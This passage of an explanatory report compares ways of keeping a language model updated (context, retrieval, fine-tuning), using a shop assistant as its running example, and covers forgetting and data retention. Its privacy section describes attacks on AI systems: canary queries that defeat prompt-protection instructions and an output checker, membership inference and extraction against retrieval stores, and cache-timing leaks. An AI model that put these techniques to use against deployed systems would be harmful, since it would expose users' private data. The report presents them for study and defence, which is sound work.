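Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding inferences from the training data to the data itself. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then gave it the full dataset in context and had it write out what followed from each document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the originals plus these additions raised accuracy close to the in-context level on reversed celebrity facts and above it in many of the hierarchy tests. The additions all followed from the original text, so the original data already contained enough information, but in too few forms.

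How the text was split for training also mattered. If a document states a fact three times in different words, the first statement makes the other two easy to predict, so their loss and gradients are small and the model learns little from them. Training on each sentence separately avoids this. It improved results for the expanded dataset but sometimes worsened them for the original articles, which contain less repetition.

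The shop could use the same method by training on "Which products have a 14-day return period?" and "I bought a lamp three weeks ago, is it too late?" alongside the rule, but it would need to do this for every rule. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two datasets and added written-out consequences for only one. On the other dataset, the model did no better than one fine-tuned without any additions.

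Training the model to reason in writing before it answers worked better. The researchers first fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented facts, then on sample reasoning from another model, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The improvement carried over to the second dataset, which they had not used for reasoning training. On two-step conclusions from the first dataset, the trained model was about as accurate as a model with all the facts in context.

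Written reasoning turns knowledge in the parameters into text in the context. The model can write "gruds are abmes", then "abmes are rony", and combine the two sentences with attention as if someone had supplied them. Written reasoning doesn't help much with a strict reversal, where no other facts lead to the answer. The model can't recall Daphne Barrington's name from the description, so it has to guess names and check what it can recall about each. It often made mistakes in these checks, and its accuracy stayed well below that of in-context learning.

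Instructions pose a similar problem to facts, because a model may learn to reproduce a rule without learning to follow it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested this with short, randomly generated Python programs. Training on a program's code alone left the model with little or no ability to compute its results. They then trained the model in two stages, first on 100 programs with worked examples of running them, then on only the code of 100 new programs. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, then gave the right output for the new programs 37% of the time without their code in context, and was more reliable with it. Still, after the first stage, training on the code of one new program worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of it.

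### Patterns with many examples

The results so far favour context, but they concern facts and rules that the training data state outright. The evidence is more mixed when the model has to learn a pattern from examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes. Using the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, they found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar data. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), however, reported in *Deeper Insights Without Updates* that on tasks with a hidden pattern, a few examples in context beat fine-tuning on thousands of times as many.

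Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute such contradictions partly to uneven conditions. They note, for instance, that Yin and colleagues trained the model for only one pass over the data. Their own experiment used artificial languages, in which a small grammar determines which strings of symbols are valid. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either in context or as training data for up to 50 passes. They compared the two paths using the best setting for each.

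A model's raw probabilities depend on what else is in its context and on how its parameters have changed, so Ghosh and colleagues compared new valid strings with strings that a single edit had made invalid. Their score is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to an invalid one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, for example 512. In-context scores varied widely. With up to 32 strings, the most that all the models could fit, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning did better for most models, and its lead grew with the number of strings. The models were then tested on versions of the grammar altered one rule at a time, without further training or new examples. The two paths performed about equally, and both did well only on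 the language closest to the original.

This is consistent with the results on facts. Ghosh and colleagues gave the model many examples of one pattern and tested it on more of the same, which is close to what training optimises. Lampinen and colleagues tested for a consequence that the training data never spelled out. We can infer little about reversals from equal scores on an altered grammar either, since the original strings don't imply the new rules. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on an invented mathematical procedure, and its results fit both sets of findings. In-context learning did better with few examples, and fine-tuning improved as they added more.

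The two groups also agree about unfamiliar words. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but switched to tokens the model had barely seen in its original training, in-context learning suffered much more than fine-tuning. A shop whose product codes look like random strings might therefore get less from the context path than these experiments with ordinary names suggest. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test adapters, models tuned to follow instructions or anything above 13 billion parameters, so their ranking may not hold for a large commercial assistant.

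A model can also score similarly by two paths but behave differently. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, taught Llama3-8B to sort pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line separated the classes, and the researchers varied its angle. In-context learning and fine-tuning used the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per class, and reached similar accuracy over all 10,000 possible pairs at similar speed.

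Their mistakes differed, however. In context, the model leaned towards judging by which of the two numbers was larger, a rule it had probably picked up in its original training. That rule corresponds to a line at 45 degrees, so the model's line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60. Fine-tuning showed a weaker bias towards 45 degrees.

The order of the examples could also override their content. When the labels in the context strictly alternated between the two classes, the model gave the next label in the sequence and ignored the numbers. Less regular orders had little or no effect. An operator whose prompt alternates between worked examples of approved and refused refunds might have the same problem.

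Fine-tuning pushed the model's internal vectors for the inputs into two clusters, one per label, while in-context learning kept more information about the individual numbers. Training with an adapter reduced the clustering. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the lost detail could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise poorly, though they only showed that the two occur together. The biases and the clustering also appeared in other models, but some newer and larger ones learned the task less well than Llama3-8B.

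Ghosh and colleagues found a similar divergence by checking which strings each path made easy or hard to predict. The results of the two paths became less similar as the number of examples grew and both got better at the language. An operator who moves examples from the prompt into fine-tuning therefore can't assume that the model will keep making the same mistakes, even if its accuracy stays the same.

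### Looking up the news or training on it

The experiments above put the material straight into the context, without a search. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential test, compared retrieval with continual pretraining. It used Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the three models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from passages of these articles, and 910 remained after manual checks. The models could either retrieve passages or train on them. One version of the training added ten paraphrases of each passage, also written by GPT-4.

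| Model | Unchanged | Retrieval | Training on the passages | Training with paraphrases | Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval gave much higher scores than training. Training on the plain passages added a few points for two models but made Llama 2 score lower than it had without any new information. Paraphrases helped all three models, consistent with what Lampinen and colleagues later found. Combining training with retrieval gave lower scores than retrieval alone, apparently because training had damaged the models' ability to use the retrieved text.

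The test suited retrieval, though, because each question came from a single passage in the store and a good search could return the answer almost word for word. The models were also small and are now several generations old, and they trained on raw text rather than on questions and answers.

Later results depend more on the task. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues on questions that require several recent facts. Retrieval improved accuracy substantially, but supervised fine-tuning had the highest accuracy overall. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Yao and colleagues on agents that write down lessons from their attempts. Training the lessons into parameters worked better than storing them externally, and the advantage was larger on types of question the agents hadn't seen before. Xu and colleagues caution that this experiment didn't compare the two methods using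 the same amount of compute.

### How many examples must a store contain?

Xu and colleagues tried to prove when a frozen model with an external memory needs more examples than a model that trains on them. Their theorem is about combinations, such as pairs of discount codes. Suppose the shop has $k$ codes, a customer may use any two together, and a rule sets the discount for each pair. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the memory contains the correct discount for $n$ of them.

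The proof is generous to retrieval and assumes that the system always answers correctly for a stored pair. For any other pair, the model has to work from the examples that the search returns. The theorem's main assumption is that its accuracy on those pairs is at most $\bar\alpha$, however it reasons about the examples. Its overall accuracy is then at most

$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

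If the shop wants an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, it can solve for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\cdot\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 100 codes, there are 4,950 pairs. Suppose the shop accepts 10% errors, so $\delta = 0.1$, and the model gets 60% of unseen pairs right. The fraction is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, so the store needs at least 3,713 pairs. The model answers three-quarters of the questions from stored pairs and gets 60% of the rest right, so 90% of its answers are correct. With 200 codes, the store would need 14,925 pairs, because doubling the number of codes roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

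A learner that finds the rule itself can manage with far fewer. Standard learning theory gives an upper limit on the number of examples it needs, proportional to

$$\frac{d\log(1/\delta) + \log(1/\beta)}{\delta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the acceptable chance that learning fails, and $d$ measures how varied the candidate rules are. The number of codes doesn't appear in the formula, although $d may grow with it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "multiply the two numbers, add a secret constant $c$, and take the remainder after dividing by a prime $p$". If $p = 101$ and the numbers 7 and 9 give 75, then $c$ must be 12, because $7 \times 9 = 63$. The learner can then work out the answer for every pair.

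That learner already knows the form of the rule and only has to find one number. The theorem requires a learner that searches a suitable set of rules containing the right one, and fine-tuning by gradient descent may not do that. The 1% score on two-fact questions shows that a model can train successfully on individual facts and still fail to combine them. The learner also loses its advantage if the discounts follow no rule, because $d$ is then as large as the number of pairs.

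The most important objection concerns $\bar\alpha$, because a capable model can often work out a rule from examples in its context. In the arithmetic case, it could do the same subtraction as the learner if it recognised the form of the rule. Xu and colleagues list several prompting methods that help models find and combine rules, such as splitting a problem into easier steps. As $\bar\alpha$ rises, the requirement shrinks quickly. For the shop with 100 codes, it falls from 3,713 pairs at 60% to 2,475 at 80% and disappears at 90%.

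Xu and colleagues accept this. If the frozen model reaches the target accuracy on unseen pairs, they say, the theorem doesn't apply to it, and retrieval may be enough for the application. They also say that a frozen system would refute the case for parameter updates in a given field if it consistently matched an updated one on new combinations, with the same experience and resources. They haven't run that comparison on a large current model.

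The shop can measure $\bar\alpha$ by leaving 200 pairs of codes out of the store, asking the assistant about them and counting the correct answers. If someone at the shop knows the discount rule, the shop could also write it into the context and repeat the test. Including the rule might make most of the stored examples unnecessary.

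## How long does a change last, and what wears it away?

The shop's assistant may give the 14-day return period correctly on the day of the change but not three months later. A change has a formal lifetime, which is how long the new line, entry or parameter values stay in place, and an effective lifetime, which is how long they keep producing the intended answers. If the search stops finding the new help article, the effective lifetime is over, even though the article may stay in the database for years.

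The shop can look up the formal lifetime in its settings and logs. To find the effective lifetime, it has to keep asking the assistant the same refund questions and note when the answers go wrong.

### Long conversations and summaries

A line in the context can lose its effect while software is still resending it with every request. One possible reason is that attention weights add up to 1, so each token competes with everything else in the context. A token with a match score of 3 gets about 0.91 of a head's attention if there are only two other tokens and both score 0. If 1,000 other tokens score 0, it gets

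$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 1000} \approx 0.02$$

The line would need a score of about 9.2 to get back to 0.91. A well-trained head can produce scores that high, so there is no fixed length at which a model must lose track of a line, but the line has to match more clearly as the conversation grows.

Software can also remove the line. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, many agents replace the older messages with a summary. If the summary mentions only that the customer asked about returns, the model no longer receives the number 14, although the chat seems to continue as before.

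*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods for keeping a model up to date, includes a test of how agents cope with longer tasks. The agents worked in web apps on chains of steps, each dependent on the one before. In Gmail, for instance, an agent had to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email. A program checked the app's state after each step, and a chain succeeded only if every step was right. Three models from 2025 completed the following shares of 30 Gmail chains at each length.

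| Model | Context limit (tokens) | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 70% | 30% | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 128,000 | 60% | 40% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 million | 47% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the decline to the growing record of earlier steps. Once the software had to summarise that record to make it fit, the model lost details it needed later. Gemini had by far the largest context window but still performed worst, so they suspect that a model's ability to use a long context matters more than the size of its window.

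However, a longer chain also offers more chances to fail. If DeepSeek got each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 34% of three-step chains, 17% of five-step chains and 3% of ten-step chains. Its Gmail results were close to these figures, so a constant error rate could explain them without any weakening of the context. In the PayPal app, its success fell more steeply than independent errors would produce, from 67% at three steps to 7% at five, but there were only 14 five-step chains. Long tasks failed more often in this test, but we can't tell from it how much of that came from length, from distance to the relevant step or from summarising.

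### Entries that go stale or drop out of the search

Until someone deletes it, an entry in an external store survives even a change of model, because the replacement can read the same text. (If the shop replaces the embedding model too, it has to recompute the index vectors.)

A saved memory can stop being true while it is still stored. ChatGPT's original saved memories, introduced in 2024, "tend to go stale over time", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. In its example, a user on a trip to Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation. When the user later wants takeaway at home, ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore that are open at five in the morning. The system OpenAI launched in June 2026 rewrites memories in the background, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

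This works for changes that follow from the calendar, but the system could not infer from the passage of time that the shop had shortened its return period. An old entry about 30 days would stay until new information contradicted it, and the system might still use it after that. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the question better, and that stale entries are often not marked as expired.

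A correct entry can also lose its effect without anyone editing it. Suppose the search returns the five best matches. When a customer asks about sending back a lamp, three lamp pages rank above the refund article, so the article comes fourth and the model receives it. Then the shop adds ten lamps, each with a page that matches the question better than the article does. The article drops to fourteenth, and the model goes back to answering from its parameters.

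### Later training

A parameter change lasts until the operator restores an older checkpoint or replaces the model, unless later training erases its effect first.

If the shop next trains the model on examples about delivery times, its answers about refunds may get worse, because they depend on many of the same parameters and the training loss does not penalize mistakes about refunds. When later training severely damages earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

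Hou and colleagues describe several measurements of how further training erodes what a model has already learned. In one study by Luo and colleagues, continued fine-tuning reduced domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the damage grew with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. On TRACE, a benchmark for models that have already had safety training, training on a series of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety behaviour. So a shop that fine-tunes an assistant only on refund conversations could make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

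Zheng and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, found that a model may still have knowledge it appears to have lost, but no longer apply it to the task in the expected way. They call this "spurious forgetting", and it accounts for some of the measured loss. It is recoverable, and freezing the model's lowest layers largely prevented it.

The most common remedy for real forgetting is replay, mixing old training examples in with the new ones. Ibrahim and colleagues combined a little replay with a schedule that raised the learning rate again when the new training began. Models of up to 10 billion parameters then learned from new text with almost no drop in performance on the old.

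Replay assumes that the old examples are still worth learning. If the shop replayed its old support conversations, it would train the 30-day rule back in. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, worked out when keeping the past does more harm than good. They compared a learner that trains on everything seen so far with one that starts afresh whenever the task changes. The fresh learner makes extra mistakes at first, while the other may carry a lasting bias from outdated data. In simplified form, if starting afresh costs $\delta$ extra errors in total and the old data cause $b$ extra errors per request, then keeping the old data reduces the average error over $N$ requests by

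$$\frac{\delta}{N} - b$$

This turns negative once $N$ exceeds $\delta / b$. If starting fresh adds 600 errors and the old data cause 2 errors per 100 requests, keeping the old data reduces total errors up to 30,000 requests and increases them beyond that. Lanzillotta and colleagues confirmed the pattern in image classification and reinforcement learning but didn't test language models. A shop can partly avoid the choice by replaying the conversations about lamps and delivery but not those that mention 30 days.

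### A matrix for measuring what survives

To compare methods, a tester needs to know how each new change affects the earlier ones, and usually measures this with a forgetting matrix. The system goes through $K$ stages of learning in a fixed order, and after each stage the tester runs the tests for all $K$ stages. $R_{i,j}$ is the score on test $j$ after stage $i$. Row 0 holds the scores before any learning.

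Suppose the shop teaches its assistant about returns, then delivery, then warranties, and gets these invented scores.

| | Returns test | Delivery test | Warranty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| After stage 1 (returns) | 80% | 35% | 50% |
| After stage 2 (delivery) | 70% | 75% | 57% |
| After stage 3 (warranties) | 60% | 65% | 85% |

The first column shows how long the effect of the returns training lasted. The training raised the score from 40% to 80%, but half of that gain was gone two stages later.

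Backward transfer (BWT) measures how much later stages helped or harmed the earlier ones. It compares each final score with the score right after that stage, and averages the differences over all $K$ stages except the last. For the shop's three stages, that gives

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(R_{3,1} - R_{1,1}) + (R_{3,2} - R_{2,2})}{2} = \frac{(60-80) + (65-75)}{2} = -15$$

Forward transfer (FWT) measures how much the earlier stages helped with a test before the model had trained for it. It compares the score just before each stage with the untrained model's score, and averages over all stages except the first:

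$$\text{FWT} = \frac{(R_{1,2} - R_{0,2}) + (R_{2,3} - R_{0,3})}{2} = \frac{(35-30) + (57-50)}{2} = 6$$

The assistant therefore lost an average of 15 percentage points on what it had learned, and earlier training gave it a head start of 6 points on new subjects. Backward transfer can mislead on its own, because a method that learns nothing has nothing to forget and scores 0, which looks like perfect retention. The score needs to be read with the diagonal of the matrix, which shows how well the model first learned each subject.

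### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies this matrix to changes in prompts as well as parameters. It tests eight methods of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in stages, with the model's written reasoning switched off.

| Method | What changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | System prompt | Software rewrites the prompt, tests the variants and keeps the best |
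| ACE | A playbook of notes in the context | A language model adds, keeps or drops notes after each batch of attempts |
| SFT | All parameters | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning |
| SDFT | All parameters | Fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards its own predictions from the previous stage (self-distillation) |
| GRPO | All parameters | Reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question |
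| SDPO | All parameters | The model writes several answers, and training favours the better ones over the worse ones |
| Cartridges | A trained key-value cache | Training produces a cache the length of 2,048 tokens, which goes in front of each request while the parameters stay frozen |
| In-place TTT | Some parameters, temporarily | The model adjusts them while processing an input and resets them before the next |

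In-place TTT shows that a parameter change needn't be long-lived. Its adjustments formally last no longer than a line in the context. (In this experiment, the researchers also trained the model between stages and kept the result.)

**New skills.** The model learned to call software tools, then to answer numerical questions about finance, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each skill. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it optimised the prompt for biology. ACE also lost earlier gains, but less severely. Only SDFT finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three tests. Scores for Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or fell.

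Each test required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could reduce the finance score to zero just by changing how the model presents its numbers. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues describe, and the scores don't show whether a drop comes from formatting or from a real loss of skill.

**Changed facts.** In the second experiment, the researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia made between November 2025 and February 2026. Each of the three stages had 500 facts that had changed from one copy to the next. A separate set of 50 questions covered facts that had not changed. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the right one.

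GEPA learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The software that rewrote the prompt was graded only on changed facts, so nothing discouraged edits that made other answers worse. With SDFT, the score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that train parameters. On changed facts, it averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second stage, and it didn't get worse on the stable facts in exchange.

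These drops are small in absolute terms. On 50 questions, going from 0.32 to 0.26 is a difference of three questions. The drop from GEPA would last only until its prompt was deleted, because GEPA didn't change the parameters. To reverse the drop from SDFT, an operator would need the earlier checkpoint.

SDFT's apparent loss of stable facts may not be real. Many of the Wikipedia changes were only new formatting or reordered lists, so the researchers built a cleaner version with genuine updates and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, neither SDFT nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the changed facts or harmed the stable ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, and SDPO had started from 0.17. The original result is therefore weak evidence that self-distillation damages stable knowledge. There is stronger evidence that SDFT fails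 to learn new facts, since it did poorly on both versions.

**A weak trend.** The third experiment used company filings from 2015 to 2020. The model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The researchers trained it on one year at a time, then tested it on past and future years. The untrained model was right about half the time.

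SDFT stayed at about 50% on past years, but accuracy on future years climbed to about 62% by the end. Cartridges scored 55% to 58% on both past and future years. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are so noisy that it often rewarded bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. GEPA filled its prompt with generic advice on reading financial reports, and ACE fitted only the past years. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed near chance.

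The 62% may be unreliable because each year has only 50 test filings, and fewer future years remain as training moves forward. If only one year is left, 62% means 31 correct predictions, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

**Changes the agent makes itself.** In the last experiment, which returned to the Gmail chains, an ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's completion rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B completed no chains without training. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by larger models, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. Both methods helped at every length. The results don't show which method is better, because each was tested on a different model and only Qwen3-8B learned from a stronger model.

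The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient for most kinds of change. They say their results aren't a definitive ranking, since nearly all the experiments ran on one small model, and larger or reasoning models might behave differently. The eight methods didn't include an ordinary searchable store, which is a serious gap for changed facts because Lewis and colleagues could update their model's answers about political leaders just by swapping the index.

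### Adapters against a table inside the model

Developers can also limit forgetting by choosing which parameters to train. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, compared three choices on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large model with an unusual component called an N-gram memory, which is a table of 320 million short vectors. For each token, the model uses the last two or three tokens to compute 16 addresses in the table, then feeds the vectors at those addresses into its second layer. The table is part of $\theta$ because training sets its contents, although the model looks things up in it as it would in an external store.

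The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami and Navajo to Amharic, with 5,000 examples for each. Wu tried training only the table rows that the examples used, training one shared adapter throughout, and training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the model before starting the next language.

To see how much this disturbed the rest of the model, Wu ran the same maths and code problems through it after each language. Drift is the size of the change in the model's final internal vectors, divided by their original size.

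| | Table only | One shared adapter | New adapter each time, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on maths after one language | 25% | 46% | 45% |
| Drift on maths after seven languages | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Maths problems solved, out of 128 (71 before training) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Code problems solved, out of 64 (51 before training) | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| Final accuracy over the seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
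| Average change on the six earlier languages, in points | −7.3 | −11.7 | −7.0 |

With the table, drift stopped growing after the first language. This wasn't because later updates had no effect. If two updates change a vector by $v_1$ and $v_2$, the squared length of the total change is

$$\lVert v_1 + v_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert v_2 \rVert^2 + 2\, v_1 \cdot v_2$$

Updates in the same direction add up, updates at right angles accumulate more slowly, and updates in opposite directions cancel. For the table, the squared drift on maths after seven languages was 15% of the sum of the squared changes from each round, so most of the movement cancelled. For the two kinds of adapter, the figures were 56% and 41%.

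Unlike adapters, the table also guarantees that the model's output stays exactly the same for any text that uses none of the rows training changed. Training on all seven languages changed a total of 0.21% of the rows, and a developer could save the old values and put them back.

The languages still interfered with one another, though, because they shared some rows, including those for the standard chat formatting around every example, and each new language overwrote them. By the model's average loss, the table forgot earlier languages as much as the shared adapter did and about twice as much as the merged adapters. Its accuracy fell less than the shared adapter's partly because it started lower. Right after the Navajo training, it got 6 of 64 words right, compared with 23 for either adapter method.

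Drift on maths and code predicted forgetting poorly, while drift on the earlier languages' own test words had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss. Much of the apparent loss and gain in mathematical ability came from whether the model finished its answer in a readable form. It gave 56 unreadable answers before training, 96 with the shared adapter and 33 with the merged adapters.

Wu recommends putting new knowledge only in the table, because a deployed model may need updates indefinitely and any drift that keeps growing will eventually damage it. After seven languages, however, the model with merged adapters had learned more, forgotten less and solved more maths problems than the one updated through the table. The recommendation therefore relies on extrapolating from seven updates to many more. Wu also used only one order of languages and one training run on this model. In an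 earlier experiment on Llama-3-8B, with a newly added table, the table also produced the least drift and merged adapters the least forgetting.

### How long providers keep chats and memories

Providers of commercial assistants set many of the formal retention periods. The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). They apply to personal accounts, and all three companies may keep some data longer for legal or security reasons.

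| Provider | Chats | Saved memories | Data for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them; logs of deleted memories up to 30 days | No fixed period stated; the 30-day limit doesn't cover chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if safety systems flag them | No separate period stated | Up to 5 years without identifying details, if the user allows training |
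| Google | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit; temporary chats 72 hours | Until the user deletes them | No general period stated; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them |

Business terms differ. Anthropic, for example, normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

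Deleting information in one place often leaves a copy in another. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a user who deletes a conversation about her wool allergy may still have a saved memory of it. She has to delete both, along with any files or connected apps that contain the same information. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject but doesn't delete the source. Google warns that after a user deletes an email in a connected app, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

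The 30-day limit covers the stored text of a conversation, but training on that conversation can affect the parameters for as long as the model exists. OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, and Google does so while its "Keep Activity" setting is on. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat for future training, but the chat's data remain in any model already trained on it and in any training run already under way.

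## What private information can leak from each path, and to whom?

Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that she is allergic to wool. If the sentence is only in the context, it can reach the shop, the company that runs the model, and anyone the assistant sends a message based on that context. If a memory service saves it, it can also reach anyone whose later questions retrieve the entry. If the shop trains the model on the conversation, anyone who uses that copy of the model might be able to extract it.

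### Secrets in the prompt

A context often contains text that the person asking isn't supposed to see, such as the shop's system prompt, a list of supplier prices or worked examples taken from real complaints. The simplest protection is an instruction not to reveal this text, but the instruction is only more text in the same context, and the attention heads can still copy the private text.

In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how well such protections work. In half of their runs, they put a canary, a distinctive marker string, among the private examples in the prompt. They then asked a question designed to get a different answer if the canary was there, and used the answer to guess whether it was, which they would get right half the time by chance.

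Two of the three defences tested were protective instructions from winning entries in a security competition. In the third, GPT-5 checked each answer and withheld it if it contained private information. The GPT-5 check stopped a plain request to reveal the data, but the canary questions got past all three defences on every model tested, and the guesses were always right. The answers were ordinary category labels, so a checker looking for private text had nothing to withhold. The most effective questions contained the canary itself, so the result shows that an outsider can confirm that a known record is in the prompt, which is easier than reading an unknown one.

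An agent may also disclose private information when no one is attacking it. To schedule a meeting, a colleague needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she is seeing a doctor. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 workplace scenarios of this kind, all solvable without any inappropriate detail. In one setup, a single agent with access to everyone's information and strict instructions to protect privacy had to collect the facts it needed before making a decision. Over three runs, Claude Fable 5.1 included 40% of the facts it should have left out at least once, and GPT-6 Astra included 19%.

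Most of these mistakes came from misjudging relevance. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included personal facts that had nothing to do with the task (0.2%), but it included 36% of the private details attached to a relevant fact and 43% of the facts that only seemed relevant. Giving each user a separate agent, with access only to that user's data, reduced the average across eight models from 37% to 19%. But those agents collected only 57% of the facts they needed, compared with 96% for the single agent.

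Asking a model questions about privacy is a poor way to predict what it will leak. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, cites the earlier benchmark PrivacyLens, which showed that a model can answer such questions correctly and still leak private information when it acts as an agent.

The key-value cache can leak information through timing. A model service can save computation by reusing the cached keys and values for the start of a prompt when another request begins the same way. If customers share this cache, a request that matches someone else's prompt gets its first word back sooner, which reveals to the sender that another customer recently sent the same text. The sender never sees the cache itself and has to guess the text, which is much easier for a standard form with one unknown field than for a long private letter. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents the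 leak but requires more computation.

How easily someone can detect a worked example in a prompt depends on how the software chooses the examples. If it picks 4 at random from a pool of 1,000, any given complaint appears in only 0.4% of prompts. Many services instead search for examples similar to the question. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) points out that submitting a complaint to such a service, even in paraphrase, is very likely to pull the stored original into the prompt. The service may then answer questions about the complaint correctly when the request contains only its opening words, which shows that the service has the rest of the text. The paper's attacks need only the service's normal answers, while several earlier attacks also needed the model's probabilities.

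### Confirming that a document is in the store

The same idea works on an external store of documents. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 30 ordinary-looking questions about a document and used the number of correct answers as the main sign that the store contained it. They tested stores of scientific and medical texts with four models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. A document from the store scored higher than one from outside it 93% to more than 99% of the time, depending on the store and the model. This probability is called the AUC, and it is 50% for an attack that only guesses.

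An attack with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, so researchers also report how many members it finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. At that rate, the 30-question attack identified between 26% and 91% of the stored documents. A commercial filter for malicious prompts flagged only 5% of the questions, and testing one document cost less than two cents.

The attacker must already have the document, and learns only that it is in the store. That can still be harmful. If a clinic's store covers only patients with one disease, finding a patient's record there reveals the diagnosis. The attack works less well when the model can answer the questions without the document.

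In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the system repeat the passages it retrieved. Naseh and colleagues found that earlier extraction attacks were easy to recognise. When they gave GPT-4o examples of what to look for, it flagged at least 92% of the requests in each of three such attacks.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, propose a defence that looks at the search results instead of the wording. A question aimed at one particular document tends to be far more similar to that document than to anything else in the store. Their method, Mirabel, estimates how high the best of $n$ similarity scores should be by chance, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the other scores. It treats a question as an attack if its best match exceeds

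$$\tau = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n} + \frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$$

The constant $c$ controls how often an ordinary question triggers the alarm, and setting it to 2.97 gives a rate of 5%. For a store of 10,000 documents with a mean similarity of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is then about 0.70. If the best match scores 0.85, the software removes that document and answers from the others. But if an honest customer's question closely matches the refund article, the software could remove the one article she needs.

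### Access rights on a store

For documents that only some people may read, the operator has a more reliable option than trying to spot suspicious questions. Software can check the user's rights before the search and restrict it to $M_u$, the entries that user $u$ may read:

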